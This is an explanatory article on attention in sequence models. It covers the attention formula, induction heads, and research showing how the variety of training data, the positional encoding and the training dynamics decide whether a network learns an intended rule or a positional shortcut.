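# When attention helps a sequence model generalise and when it strengthens shortcuts

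## What attention computes and what counts as a shortcut

Attention lets a neural network combine information from different positions in a sequence, in proportions that it computes for each input. It is the core of the transformer, which underlies most current large language models, and researchers also apply it to images, music and genomes. Because attention can match an item by its content, regardless of its position, a network that uses it can often apply a learned rule to sequences that were not in its training data. Attention can match a misleading cue just as well, and shortcut learning is reliance on a cue that accompanies the right answer throughout the training data but fails elsewhere. Whether a network learns the rule or the cue can depend on its training data, the objective that training minimises, and its architecture (how its parts are arranged).

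### The attention formula

A sequence model receives its input as tokens, which may be word pieces, single symbols or patches of an image. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. An attention layer multiplies every embedding by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching. Values carry the information that moves from one position to another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the operation that most models now use as

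Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. For one query the calculation runs as follows. Multiply the query entry by entry with each key and add up the products, which gives one score per token. Divide each score by √d. Then apply the softmax: raise e to each score and divide by the total, so that the results lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. These are the attention weights. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

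Dividing by √d keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with d, the dimension of the queries and keys. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so unscaled scores tend to be larger in magnitude in higher dimensions. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its output hardly responds to small changes, so the gradients used for training become very small.

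As an example, we can compute the output at the third position of the sequence "dog", "cat", "?". In this example, each key has four entries, which indicate in order whether the token is "dog", is "cat", is in first position and is in second position. Entries in real networks rarely have such readable meanings. The query at "?" is (6, 0, 0, 0). Since d is 4, we divide each score by 2.

| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Attention weight | Value |
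|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.91 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.045 | (0, 1) |
| ? | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.045 | (0, 0) |

The output is 0.91 × (1, 0) + 0.045 × (0, 1) + 0.045 × (0, 0) = (0.91, 0.045), which is almost entirely the value of "dog".

An attention head is a unit that computes its own set of weights in this way. Averaging over many positions blurs detail, so Vaswani and colleagues ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices. Models that generate text also mask later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

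### Matching by content and by position

The formula does not depend on word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each token's embedding. Queries and keys are computed from that sum, so a score can depend on what a token is, where it stands, or both. Multiplying out the score gives four terms: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. *DeBERTa* (2020) sets out the same four terms for a language model that represents content and position with separate vectors.

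The query in the example matched the entry for "dog", so its scores were content-based. A second head with the query (0, 0, 6, 0) would match the entry for "stands first", so its scores would be position-based. On "dog cat ?" the two heads produce the same weights and the same output. On "cat dog ?" the content head still puts 0.91 on "dog", while the position head puts 0.91 on "cat". If "dog" came first in every training sequence, we could not tell from the training examples which head the network had learned.

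*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) documents purely positional heads in Google's Gemma 7B, including one in the first layer that attends to the previous token. Other circuits need to match both content and position, such as the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

Many recent models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, use rotary positions instead of added ones. They rotate queries and keys by an angle proportional to position, so the rotation's effect on the score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* that this entangles content with position. They trained two otherwise identical transformers to find, for instance, the letter three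 places to the left of a given letter in a random string. The rotary model mostly failed to learn the rule, reaching 11% accuracy, while a variant that matches content and position separately reached 95%.

### Three ways of handling the past

Researchers introduced attention to translation to relieve a bottleneck in earlier neural models. These models used recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, which read a sequence in order and keep a state of fixed size. One network compressed the source sentence into a single vector, and another produced the translation from it. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) conjectured that a single vector could not hold all the information in a long sentence. Their model kept one vector for each source word and computed a new weighted mixture of these vectors for each word it produced. They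 measured English–French translation with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations. With training sentences of up to 50 words, their model scored 26.75 and the older design scored 17.82. Trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, their model scored 21.50, still higher than the older design trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

That model still used recurrent networks for both the encoder and the decoder. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence in 2017, mainly because a recurrent network processes tokens one at a time and so cannot process a training sequence in parallel. Removing it also shortened the path between distant tokens. Attention connects any two positions in one step, whereas a recurrent layer passes information through every position in between. A convolutional layer combines only the tokens inside a fixed-width window, so connecting distant tokens takes several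 layers.

Attention requires a transformer that generates text to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which grows with every new token. *Mamba* (2023) states that attention "explicitly does not compress context at all". Mamba is a state-space model, a recurrent design with a mostly linear state update that trains in parallel. Linear attention, a close relative, drops the softmax and adds each key–value pair into one matrix, S ← S + kvᵀ, which later queries read from. The matrix stays the same size as tokens are added, so stored pairs begin to interfere with one another. *Priming* (2026) calls the cache "eidetic" memory and the state "fading" memory.

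How much the compression hurts prediction depends on the task and the training. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained language models that differed only in this component. On rare word pairs that had already occurred in the same text, where recalling the earlier occurrence helps, the four linear designs had a prediction loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than standard attention. On all other tokens the difference was at most 0.04. Yet a single linear layer trained directly on recall retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 associations, so the state had spare capacity. Only about 1.7% of tokens in ordinary text were such rare pairs. When Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences within the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from long context, the long-distance gap to a normally trained attention model closed, although general prediction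 got slightly worse. Part of the gap therefore came from the data and the objective rather than the architecture.

Hybrid models contain both attention layers and recurrent layers; *Transformer-FSQ* (2026) lists Kimi K3 and Nemotron-H as current examples. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues tested two smaller hybrids by erasing either the attention cache or the recurrent state after the model had read a text. The models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up specific items when they had only the cache, and none when they had only the state. An instruction to answer in a particular language survived when they had only the state, but its effect almost vanished when they had only the cache. Because erasing half of a model's memory puts it in an abnormal condition, the researchers also paired the cache from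 one text with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the fact in the answer came from the text that supplied the cache, and the language came from the text that supplied the state.

### Shortcuts and the two meanings of overfitting

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its simplest demonstration is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the shapes in the same positions, but guessed randomly when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned to use location instead of the intended feature, shape.

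The definition rests on someone's intention, since the training images supported both rules equally. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. A working one is enough here: a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution, is not the intended rule, and fails when the distribution changes. (A *parallel* shortcut, a way to compute a step-by-step process in far fewer layers than steps, is a separate notion and can be exactly correct.)

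People often call a shortcut "overfitting", a word with two meanings. In the textbook sense, a network fits noise in its training sample, for example by memorising a few wrong labels. The error shows up on a second sample from the same source because the noise there is different. A network that learned the location of stars has instead fitted a regularity that holds in every sample from that source and breaks only outside it. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) concludes that a test set from the same distribution can estimate the first kind of overfitting, whereas assessing a shortcut depends on kinds of data not yet seen.

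Suppose the intended rule f and the shortcut g are perfectly correlated, meaning that f(x) = g(x) for every input x the training distribution can produce. Then f and g give the same answers, and make the same number of errors, on any held-out sample from that distribution, however large. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different predictors with equally good held-out scores. They distinguish this from cases in which the cue improves the held-out score, such as a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected judgements that the image alone might not support.

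Near-perfect correlations are almost as hard to notice as perfect ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a small network whose intended rule compares two inputs. A third input, the shortcut, gives the right answer on its own in all but a small share of examples. The paper proves that when this share shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the examples where the shortcut works and to 0 on the exceptions. Average accuracy stays high because the exceptions are so few. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that, when the share is constant, the network eventually learns the intended rule while retaining the shortcut.

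Neither that network nor the one that sorted stars from moons had attention. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared architectures on images in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. A plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all preferred colour, which the researchers think is because colour is the simplest cue to describe. Architecture can still matter. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used location to sort the stars from the moons.

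### What an experiment has to settle

Telling a rule from a shortcut requires an out-of-distribution test, in which the inputs are drawn differently from the training inputs and chosen so that the rule and the shortcut give different answers. The inputs also need a clear right answer. White noise, for example, differs from an animal classifier's training data but has no correct label. Interpreting such an experiment requires identifying the intended rule, the shortcut, the input that separates them, and what the experimenters varied.

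In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. For scoring, the intended rule was proper nesting, meaning that every closing bracket needs an earlier opening one to match. The shortcut was to check whether the two kinds of bracket were equally frequent. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, and all 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The rules disagree on strings with equal counts but bad nesting, such as ")(". On these strings, some networks mostly applied the nesting rule, others counted, and a small group used only the first bracket.

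Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of heads, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the random starting weights and the order of the data. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, though two-layer networks were more likely to learn nesting. Weight decay made nesting more likely in two-layer networks and counting more likely in three-layer ones. Networks with identical settings could still behave differently because of the random seed alone.

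The same spread appears in a full-sized language model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the transformer BERT 100 times on a single dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Held-out accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

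## Copying a token by its content or by its position

Li and colleagues varied the network and its training settings but kept the task the same. The training data can also influence which rule a network learns. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) kept a small attention model fixed and changed the distances between repeated tokens in its training sequences. The model copied from a memorised position when the distances hardly varied, but found the right token by its content when they varied enough.

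### How an induction head works

The content rule in this task is the one an induction head follows. Suppose a model has read A B C A B and must predict the next token. The induction rule gives C, because C followed B the first time. To copy C, the model has to attend to C from the second B, but C's embedding doesn't encode the B before it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how trained transformers use two heads in successive layers to predict C after the second B in a sequence such as B C … B. A previous-token head in an early layer writes information about each token into the vector at the next position, so the vector at C also records that B came before it. In a later layer, the query at the second B matches that record, and the induction head copies C. The same circuit works for any pair of tokens at any distance within the context.

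Researchers link induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. In small attention-only models, removing these heads impairs in-context learning. The heads also appear abruptly during training, at the same time as in-context learning sharply improves. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, which have more layers and components.

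Induction heads in language models seem to match mainly by content. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) estimates from a head's weights how strongly its scores depend on rotary positions. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with stronger induction behaviour depended less on position, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. Many other heads also depended little on position, so the measure can identify candidate induction heads but cannot prove that a head performs induction.

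### A task that two rules solve

Each sequence in Kawata and colleagues' task contains a special trigger token twice. The model reads up to the second trigger and must repeat the token that followed the first. There are ℓ₁ random filler tokens before the first trigger and ℓ₂ between the answer and the second trigger, so the answer is at position ℓ₁ + 2 and the second trigger is at position T = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + 3.

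In every training sequence the two gaps are equal, ℓ₁ = ℓ₂ = ℓ, so the answer is always at the middle position, (T + 1)/2. With ℓ = 3, for instance, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A test sequence with gaps of 1 and 5 has the same length, but its answer is at position 3.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
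| Training, gaps 3 and 3 | filler | filler | filler | trigger | answer | filler | filler | filler | trigger |
| Test, gaps 1 and 5 | filler | trigger | answer | filler | filler | filler | filler | filler | trigger |

The induction rule finds the answer in both rows. The midpoint rule reads position 5 in both rows, which holds a filler in the test sequence. The midpoint rule is a shortcut that gives the same answer as the intended induction rule on every training sequence.

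### How one gradient step stores both rules

Kawata and colleagues analysed a single attention layer. Each token's embedding has three blocks, which record its position, its identity and the identity of the previous token. The third block supplies the information that a previous-token head would otherwise compute. A value matrix turns the attended embeddings into a prediction, and a key-query matrix W combines the usual query and key matrices. The attention score from the second trigger, at position T, to position t is xₜᵀWx_T. Both matrices start at zero. Training consists of one gradient step on the value matrix, followed by one on W.

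While W is zero, all scores are equal and every position has an attention weight of 1/T. The answer always occurs somewhere in the sequence, so a token that is present is more likely to be the answer than one that is absent. The first step therefore trains the value matrix to copy, so the model tends to output whichever token attention selects. This copying works through both the identity block and the previous-token block.

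The step on W then raises the scores of positions from which copying gives the right answer. With ℓ = 3 these are position 5, which holds the answer, and position 6, whose previous-token block records it. The gradient pairs the features of these positions with the features of the query at position 9. Features that change randomly between sequences, such as the identity of the answer, largely average out. For a single trigger token w, the main part of the result is

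W ∝ (1/9) · u vᵀ, with u = (p₅ + p₆, 0, e_w) and v = (p₉, e_w, 0).

Here p₅ is a vector that marks position 5, e_w marks the trigger, and the commas separate the three blocks. Multiplying out the product gives both rules:

- The positional term pairs p₉ with p₅ + p₆. From position 9, it directs attention to positions 5 and 6.
- The content term pairs e_w in the query's identity block with e_w in the other token's previous-token block. From a trigger, it directs attention to the token that followed the earlier trigger.

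There are also two mixed terms, one from the trigger's identity to positions 5 and 6, and one from position 9 to the token after the trigger. Kawata and colleagues leave them out of their informal explanation but include them in the proof.

In the test sequence with gaps 1 and 5, the content term adds 1/9 to the score of position 3, and the positional term adds 1/9 to the scores of positions 5 and 6. The mixed terms double all three scores, so they remain tied. Smaller corrections in the full expression for W break the tie by lowering position 3 from 9/81 to 7/81 (before the doubling) and leaving positions 5 and 6 unchanged. The theory uses a very large learning rate, so the softmax gives positions 5 and 6 almost all of the attention despite their small lead. The model outputs the filler at position 5.

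When ℓ instead varies uniformly from 3 to 8, only a sixth of the training sequences link position 9 to position 5. The others link 11 to 6, 13 to 7, and so on, up to 19 to 10. The positional term for position 9 therefore has a strength of only 1/6 × 1/9, or about 0.019. Sequences of every length strengthen the same content term, so that term's strength is the average of 1/9, 1/11, …, 1/19, or about 0.076, which is now roughly four times the strength of the positional term.

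More trigger types have the opposite effect. Each sequence contains only one type of trigger and strengthens the content term for that type alone, so with k equally common types each content term has 1/k of its original strength. The positional term is unchanged, because sequences of the same length strengthen the same link between positions whatever their trigger. In the example, four trigger types would reduce the content term from 0.076 to 0.019, about level with the positional term. This comparison ignores the mixed terms, so it illustrates the trend but does not locate the actual crossing point.

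### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues summarise the competition in one number. If q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, the max-sum ratio is

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ).

The numerator represents the strongest positional link, and the denominator represents the content term with one trigger type. Both use ℓ instead of T, which simplifies the formula and changes the result by at most a constant factor.

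| Gaps in training | Calculation | R |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | (1/3) / (1/3) | 1 |
| 3 to 8, equally often | (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/8) | 0.27 |
| 10 to 15, equally often | (1/10) / (1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/15) | 0.20 |
| 3 in 90% of sequences, 4 to 8 in 2% each | 0.300 / 0.318 | 0.94 |

The ratio depends on how evenly the training signal spreads over the gaps. The ranges 3 to 8 and 10 to 15 each contain six gaps, but the ratio is lower for 10 to 15 because its shortest gap makes up a smaller share of the sum. The 90% case also contains six gaps, yet its ratio is almost as high as with a single gap.

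The central theorem covers training on unlimited data and gives two thresholds for R, both of order 1/k, where k is the number of trigger types. If R is below the lower threshold, the trained model gives the right answer for every pair of gaps that fits into the maximum sequence length. If R is above the upper threshold, the model fails on at least one test sequence. The proof constructs such a sequence by filling every gap with copies of one token, u. The positional term then leads the model to a u, which it outputs instead of the answer.

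The theorem does not specify the constants in either threshold, so we cannot use it to decide whether R = 0.27 is low enough for two trigger types. It also does not cover values between the thresholds. The failure result guarantees only that the model fails on at least one sequence, not that it has any particular error rate. Still, the theorem assumes unlimited data, so the common remedy of adding more sequences does not remove the shortcut if they have the same distribution of gaps. A second theorem gives the same result for finite samples, but the number of sequences it requires grows with at least the fifth power of the vocabulary size.

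*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes training text by its frequency, which is how often a token repeats an earlier one, and its reliability, which is how often the next token then repeats as well. Unlike the ratio, neither statistic takes into account the distance between repetitions. In the trigger task, the answer always follows the second trigger, so reliability is complete even when the gap never varies.

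### The cheapest training distribution

Longer gaps lower R but make training take more compute, since the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. If the gaps start at 1 and are equally common, R falls only with the logarithm of the number of gaps, so reducing R to 1/k requires a range of gaps that grows exponentially with k. If the gaps start at around k, a range of order k is enough.

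Kawata and colleagues also derived the distribution that keeps R at or below 1/k with the smallest average ℓ², their measure of computation per sequence. It uses only gaps from 1 to k, each with a frequency proportional to its length. For four trigger types, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data. Every q_ℓ/ℓ is then 0.1, R is 1/4, and the average ℓ² is 10. A uniform distribution starting at 1 would need gaps up to 31 to bring R to 1/4 or below, and its average ℓ² would be 336.

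This solution is more useful for the general shape of the data than for exact values, because it sets the threshold at exactly 1/k, while the theorem gives only the order of magnitude. With one trigger type, for example, the constraint becomes R ≤ 1, which a single fixed gap satisfies, even though that is the least varied training set possible. The formal proof also assumes gaps of at least 4, whereas the optimal distribution starts at 1.

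### Accuracy and errors on unequal gaps

To test the theory, Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer model on 8,192 sequences for each combination of shortest and longest gap between 3 and 15. They tested each model on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. For a given shortest gap, accuracy tended to rise as the longest gap increased. With more trigger types, models needed a wider range of gaps to succeed, as the theory predicts. None of the test sequences were longer than those in training, so these results confirm that a model can handle a displaced trigger but do not test the theorem's claim about other lengths.

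The key-query matrices showed the same change. For two trigger types and ℓ = 3, the largest entries linked position 9 to position 5, even though this gap is shorter than the formal proof allows. For gaps from 3 to 8, the positional links were spread out and weak, and the content term dominated.

The theory also predicts which wrong tokens a model will output. Suppose a model trained on gaps from 3 to 8 is tested on a sequence with gaps of 2 and 8, where the second trigger is at position 13 and the answer is at position 4. A model that applies the midpoint rule outputs the token at position 7. A model can also output the token at position 5, where the answer was in the shortest training sequences. This "leftmost" error arises from the mixed term that links the trigger's identity to fixed positions, because short sequences produce the strongest links. Both errors occurred, but less often as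 the longest gap increased. Midpoint errors were most common when the shortest and longest gaps were similar in length. The counts include some cases in which the wrong position happened to hold the right token.

### Learning the previous-token step

At each position, the one-layer model's input includes the identity of the previous token, and the model could hardly succeed without it. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) analyses a single standard head without this information, on random sequences in which only one token follows an earlier copy of the query token. The head's attention peaks on that token with probability at most 1/(T − 2), or one in seven for T = 9. Supplying the previous token makes the task solvable in one layer, but the model then does not have to learn half of the induction circuit.

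Kawata and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with a three-layer transformer whose embeddings contained only position and identity. The model had separate key and query matrices and feedforward layers, and they trained all its parameters together with the AdamW optimiser on 32,768 sequences. The shortest gap ranged from 4 to 20 and the longest from 4 to 40. More varied gaps again raised accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced both positional errors, but the transition was less sharp than in the one-layer model.

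This experiment is the best evidence that the effect does not depend on the one-step training procedure or on the ready-made previous-token block. However, it used only one trigger type, so it could not test the predicted effect of more triggers. Training also stopped once accuracy on equal gaps exceeded 90%, so it is unclear whether longer training would have strengthened the content rule or the shortcut.

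In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied how a single attention layer learns the previous-token copying step. They found that it appears abruptly once the amount of training data passes a threshold. When they replaced softmax attention with linear attention, a milder transition came first and the attention pattern then developed smoothly. In a full induction circuit, the amount of data might therefore matter for the early layer and the variety of gaps for the later one. Kawata and colleagues leave the joint training of the two layers as an open problem.

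### More data and more varied data

In another model of attention, the number of examples decides between position and content. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, gave an attention layer sequences of two random vectors. The layer had to reproduce a mixture of the two, with mixing weights given by

(1 − ω) · softmax(content scores) + ω · A.

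The matrix A is fixed and depends only on position. The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the target is positional. When ω = 0.3, for example, 70% of the weighting comes from content and 30% from A.

Cui and colleagues derived the exact training loss in the limit where the number of examples n and the vector dimension d both grow with their ratio α = n/d fixed. They found two minima. At the positional minimum, the trained weights align with the position vectors and have no overlap with the target's content direction. At the semantic minimum, the reverse holds. Over a sizeable range of ω, the positional minimum has the lower training loss until α passes a critical value, after which the semantic minimum does. A more positional target raises that critical value.

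They also compared attention with a simple linear layer whose mixing weights could depend only on position. For ω = 0.3, attention had a higher test error than the linear layer while it relied on position. Its error became lower only once it had switched to matching by content and had enough training data to learn which content mattered.

The positional solution here is not a shortcut in the same sense as the midpoint rule. When ω is below 1, the target depends partly on content, so a purely positional rule makes errors on ordinary held-out data. More examples from the same source expose those errors. In the trigger task, the midpoint rule makes no errors on such data, and only a change in the distribution of gaps can weaken it. Whether a larger dataset will help therefore depends on whether the cue ever fails within it.

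Cui and colleagues' result also concerns which minimum is lowest, but training may not reach that minimum. To reach the semantic minimum in their main experiments, they started gradient descent at the target's own weights, which a real learner would not know. From random starting points, training could end at either minimum or get stuck elsewhere. The abrupt switch also depends on the form of the target. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) places the positional part inside the target's softmax instead of adding it afterwards. The best solution then moves smoothly from content to position as ω increases.

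### Shortcuts with relative positions

The trigger model uses absolute positions, with a separate marker for each place in the sequence. Rotary positions instead affect the attention score only through the distance between tokens. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) notes that earlier theories of induction heads omitted rotary positions, and Kawata and colleagues leave relative positions for future work.

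With a single training gap, a head can still learn a shortcut, but a different one. For ℓ = 3, the answer is always four places before the second trigger, so the head can learn to look back four places. On the test sequence with gaps 1 and 5, this rule also leads to position 5, which is wrong. But it gives the right answer whenever the second gap is 3, regardless of the first gap, so a test that changed only the first gap would detect the midpoint rule but not the fixed-distance rule.

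A rule that copies a token by its relative position can carry over well to longer sequences. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained one-layer models to copy the second-to-last token in sequences of 8 to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, the model with rotary position embeddings reached 83% accuracy, while the model with learned absolute positions reached about 7%, close to the chance level of 5%. The second model's vectors for positions beyond 16 were never trained, so they held no information about the task.

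The rotary model kept looking the right distance back, but its attention spread over more tokens. In Singh and colleagues' analysis, the weight on the correct token in a sequence of length L is

1 / (1 + (L − 1)r),

where r is the average of e raised to each other token's score minus the correct token's score. As long as r stays about the same, the weight falls as L grows. The same property would preserve a mistaken fixed-distance rule: rotary positions transfer the distance a head has learned, whether or not that distance reflects the intended rule.

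Varied gaps affect a head that uses only distance more than one that uses absolute positions. The midpoint lies 4 places back when ℓ = 3 and 5 places back when ℓ = 4, so the head must score distance 4 above distance 5 in the first case and below it in the second. A head that uses only distance cannot do both, because it gives each distance the same score in both sequences. An absolute-position head can avoid this conflict by storing a separate link for each length.

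Han, Chai and Wang (2026) prove a related result for sequences longer than those in training in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*. If a head's positional score has a single highest point, the head can still attend at a fixed distance in longer sequences, but not at a distance that grows with the sequence. In small one-layer transformers trained on up to 20 tokens and tested on up to 80, the theory correctly separated the 6 combinations of task and position scheme that generalised from the 29 that did not. An induction task generalised even where the positional theory predicted failure, because the head could find the target by content.

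The choice of relative scheme also matters. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, so a head that uses only position always gives the most weight to the nearest available token. Singh and colleagues found that a one-layer ALiBi model could copy from one place back with about 97% accuracy, but from two places back with only 11–13%. A single position-only head could not learn to look back four places either, so ALiBi would rule out a shortcut here that rotary positions allow.

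Deeper networks can still depend on the distances they trained on. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained eight-layer transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay. One marker followed the tokens to be copied, and an identical marker showed where to repeat them. In principle, a network could match the markers to find the source at any delay. After training on delays of 15 to 25, the networks were accurate within that range and much less accurate outside it, even though the total sequence length never changed. At new delays, networks with rotary positions did worst and networks without any explicit position scheme did best, but small networks without explicit positions struggled to learn the task at all.

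Training on a wider range of delays improved copying at longer, unseen delays, but the improvement was smaller than the increase in the range. This agrees with Kawata and colleagues' general prediction, but the wider range also included longer delays, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety. Nevermann and Gros reported the best of five training runs and did not examine the attention circuits. They suspect that the networks had trouble resolving the distance to the earlier marker. If so, the failure at new delays would come from carrying out the right procedure imprecisely, and not necessarily from a positional shortcut.

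## One attention layer trained on partly wrong labels

Kawata and colleagues' theory covers how the attention scores change in a single gradient step from equal weights. Over many steps, training moves attention away from every token that is less useful than the current average, even an informative one. This helps a model ignore noise, but it can also take attention away from the intended cue or help the model fit wrong labels.

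### Why training concentrates attention

Let a_j be the score of token j and s_j the attention weight that the softmax gives it. Suppose each token has a fixed usefulness g_j, which measures how strongly its value supports the training label, and the output is the weighted sum

z = Σ s_i g_i.

A higher z is a better prediction. Because the weights sum to 1, raising one score increases that token's weight and lowers all the others. The derivatives of the softmax are

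∂s_j/∂a_j = s_j(1 − s_j), and ∂s_i/∂a_j = −s_i s_j for every other token i.

Multiplying each derivative by the token's usefulness and adding up gives

∂z/∂a_j = s_j g_j − s_j Σ s_i g_i = s_j(g_j − z).

Training therefore raises a token's score only if its usefulness is above the current weighted average. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same expression for the training loss, with the signs reversed because the loss falls as predictions improve. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning uses updates of this form, which favour actions whose reward is higher than expected.

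In one example, a shortcut cue has usefulness 1.0, the intended cue 0.8 and a noise token 0. We start from equal weights and add the gradient to the scores at each step.

| Step | Weights (shortcut, intended, noise) | Average z | Gradient on shortcut | Gradient on intended cue | Gradient on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60 | +0.133 | +0.067 | −0.200 |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.36, 0.22 | 0.71 | +0.122 | +0.034 | −0.156 |
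| 4 | 0.49, 0.35, 0.15 | 0.78 | +0.110 | +0.008 | −0.119 |
| 6 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.82 | +0.100 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| 10 | 0.67, 0.26, 0.07 | 0.88 | +0.081 | −0.021 | −0.060 |

Training raises both cues' scores at first. The average passes 0.8 after five steps, and from then on training lowers the intended cue's score, although the cue is as informative as before. The intended cue's attention weight starts to fall earlier, after step 2, because the shortcut's score rises faster.

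The harm appears only when the shortcut stops working. If its usefulness drops to 0 on new data, the output is 0.27 with equal weights and 0.21 with the weights from step 10. The output approaches 0 if training continues until the shortcut has nearly all the attention.

The example leaves out several features of real training. Value vectors also change. Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a query that attends more to a token has more influence on that token's value, which then becomes more useful to the query. Scores are computed from shared key and query matrices, so they can't all change independently. The example also rewards a higher output without limit, whereas the gradient of the usual losses shrinks as predictions improve.

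Even within the formula, a score hardly changes if the token's weight is tiny or if the attended tokens are about equally useful. This effect can cause researchers to miss important attention scores when they use gradients to find them, and *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proposes a correction.

### Which token attention selects

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, studied where this process ends. Their layer has one trainable query p, and a token's usefulness is its value multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. To select one token in each training sequence, p must give its key k the highest score. The max-margin solution is the shortest p for which

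p · (k_selected − k_other) ≥ 1

holds for every other token in every sequence. This is the same problem that a support vector machine solves when it separates two groups of points with the widest possible gap.

If each sequence has a single token that is most useful for fitting the training labels, the direction of the lowest-loss query approaches the max-margin direction for those tokens as the limit on the query's norm grows. The softmax then puts almost all its weight on one token. In the example above, that token would be the shortcut.

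Gradient descent does not always reach that solution. It is guaranteed to do so from any starting point only when there is a single training sequence and all the other tokens in it are equally useful. In general, a query that starts close enough to a locally optimal direction converges to it. This direction selects tokens that are more useful than the ones nearest to them on the margin, but they may not be the most useful overall.

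We can see this by giving the three tokens in the example one-number keys: 1 for the intended cue, 0 for noise and −1 for the shortcut. The query is then a single number p, and raising the intended cue's score lowers the shortcut's by the same amount. If p starts at 0, training moves attention to the shortcut. If p starts above about 0.33, the point at which the intended cue has 45% of the attention weight, training moves attention to the intended cue. The starting point can determine which cue training favours, even when the data and the architecture are the same.

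Tarzanagh and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on the image dataset CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs (passes through the data). Its attention concentrated on fewer image patches as the key-query weights grew, which agrees with the theory. But their gradient-descent theorems hold the values fixed and describe a limit that a real network may never approach.

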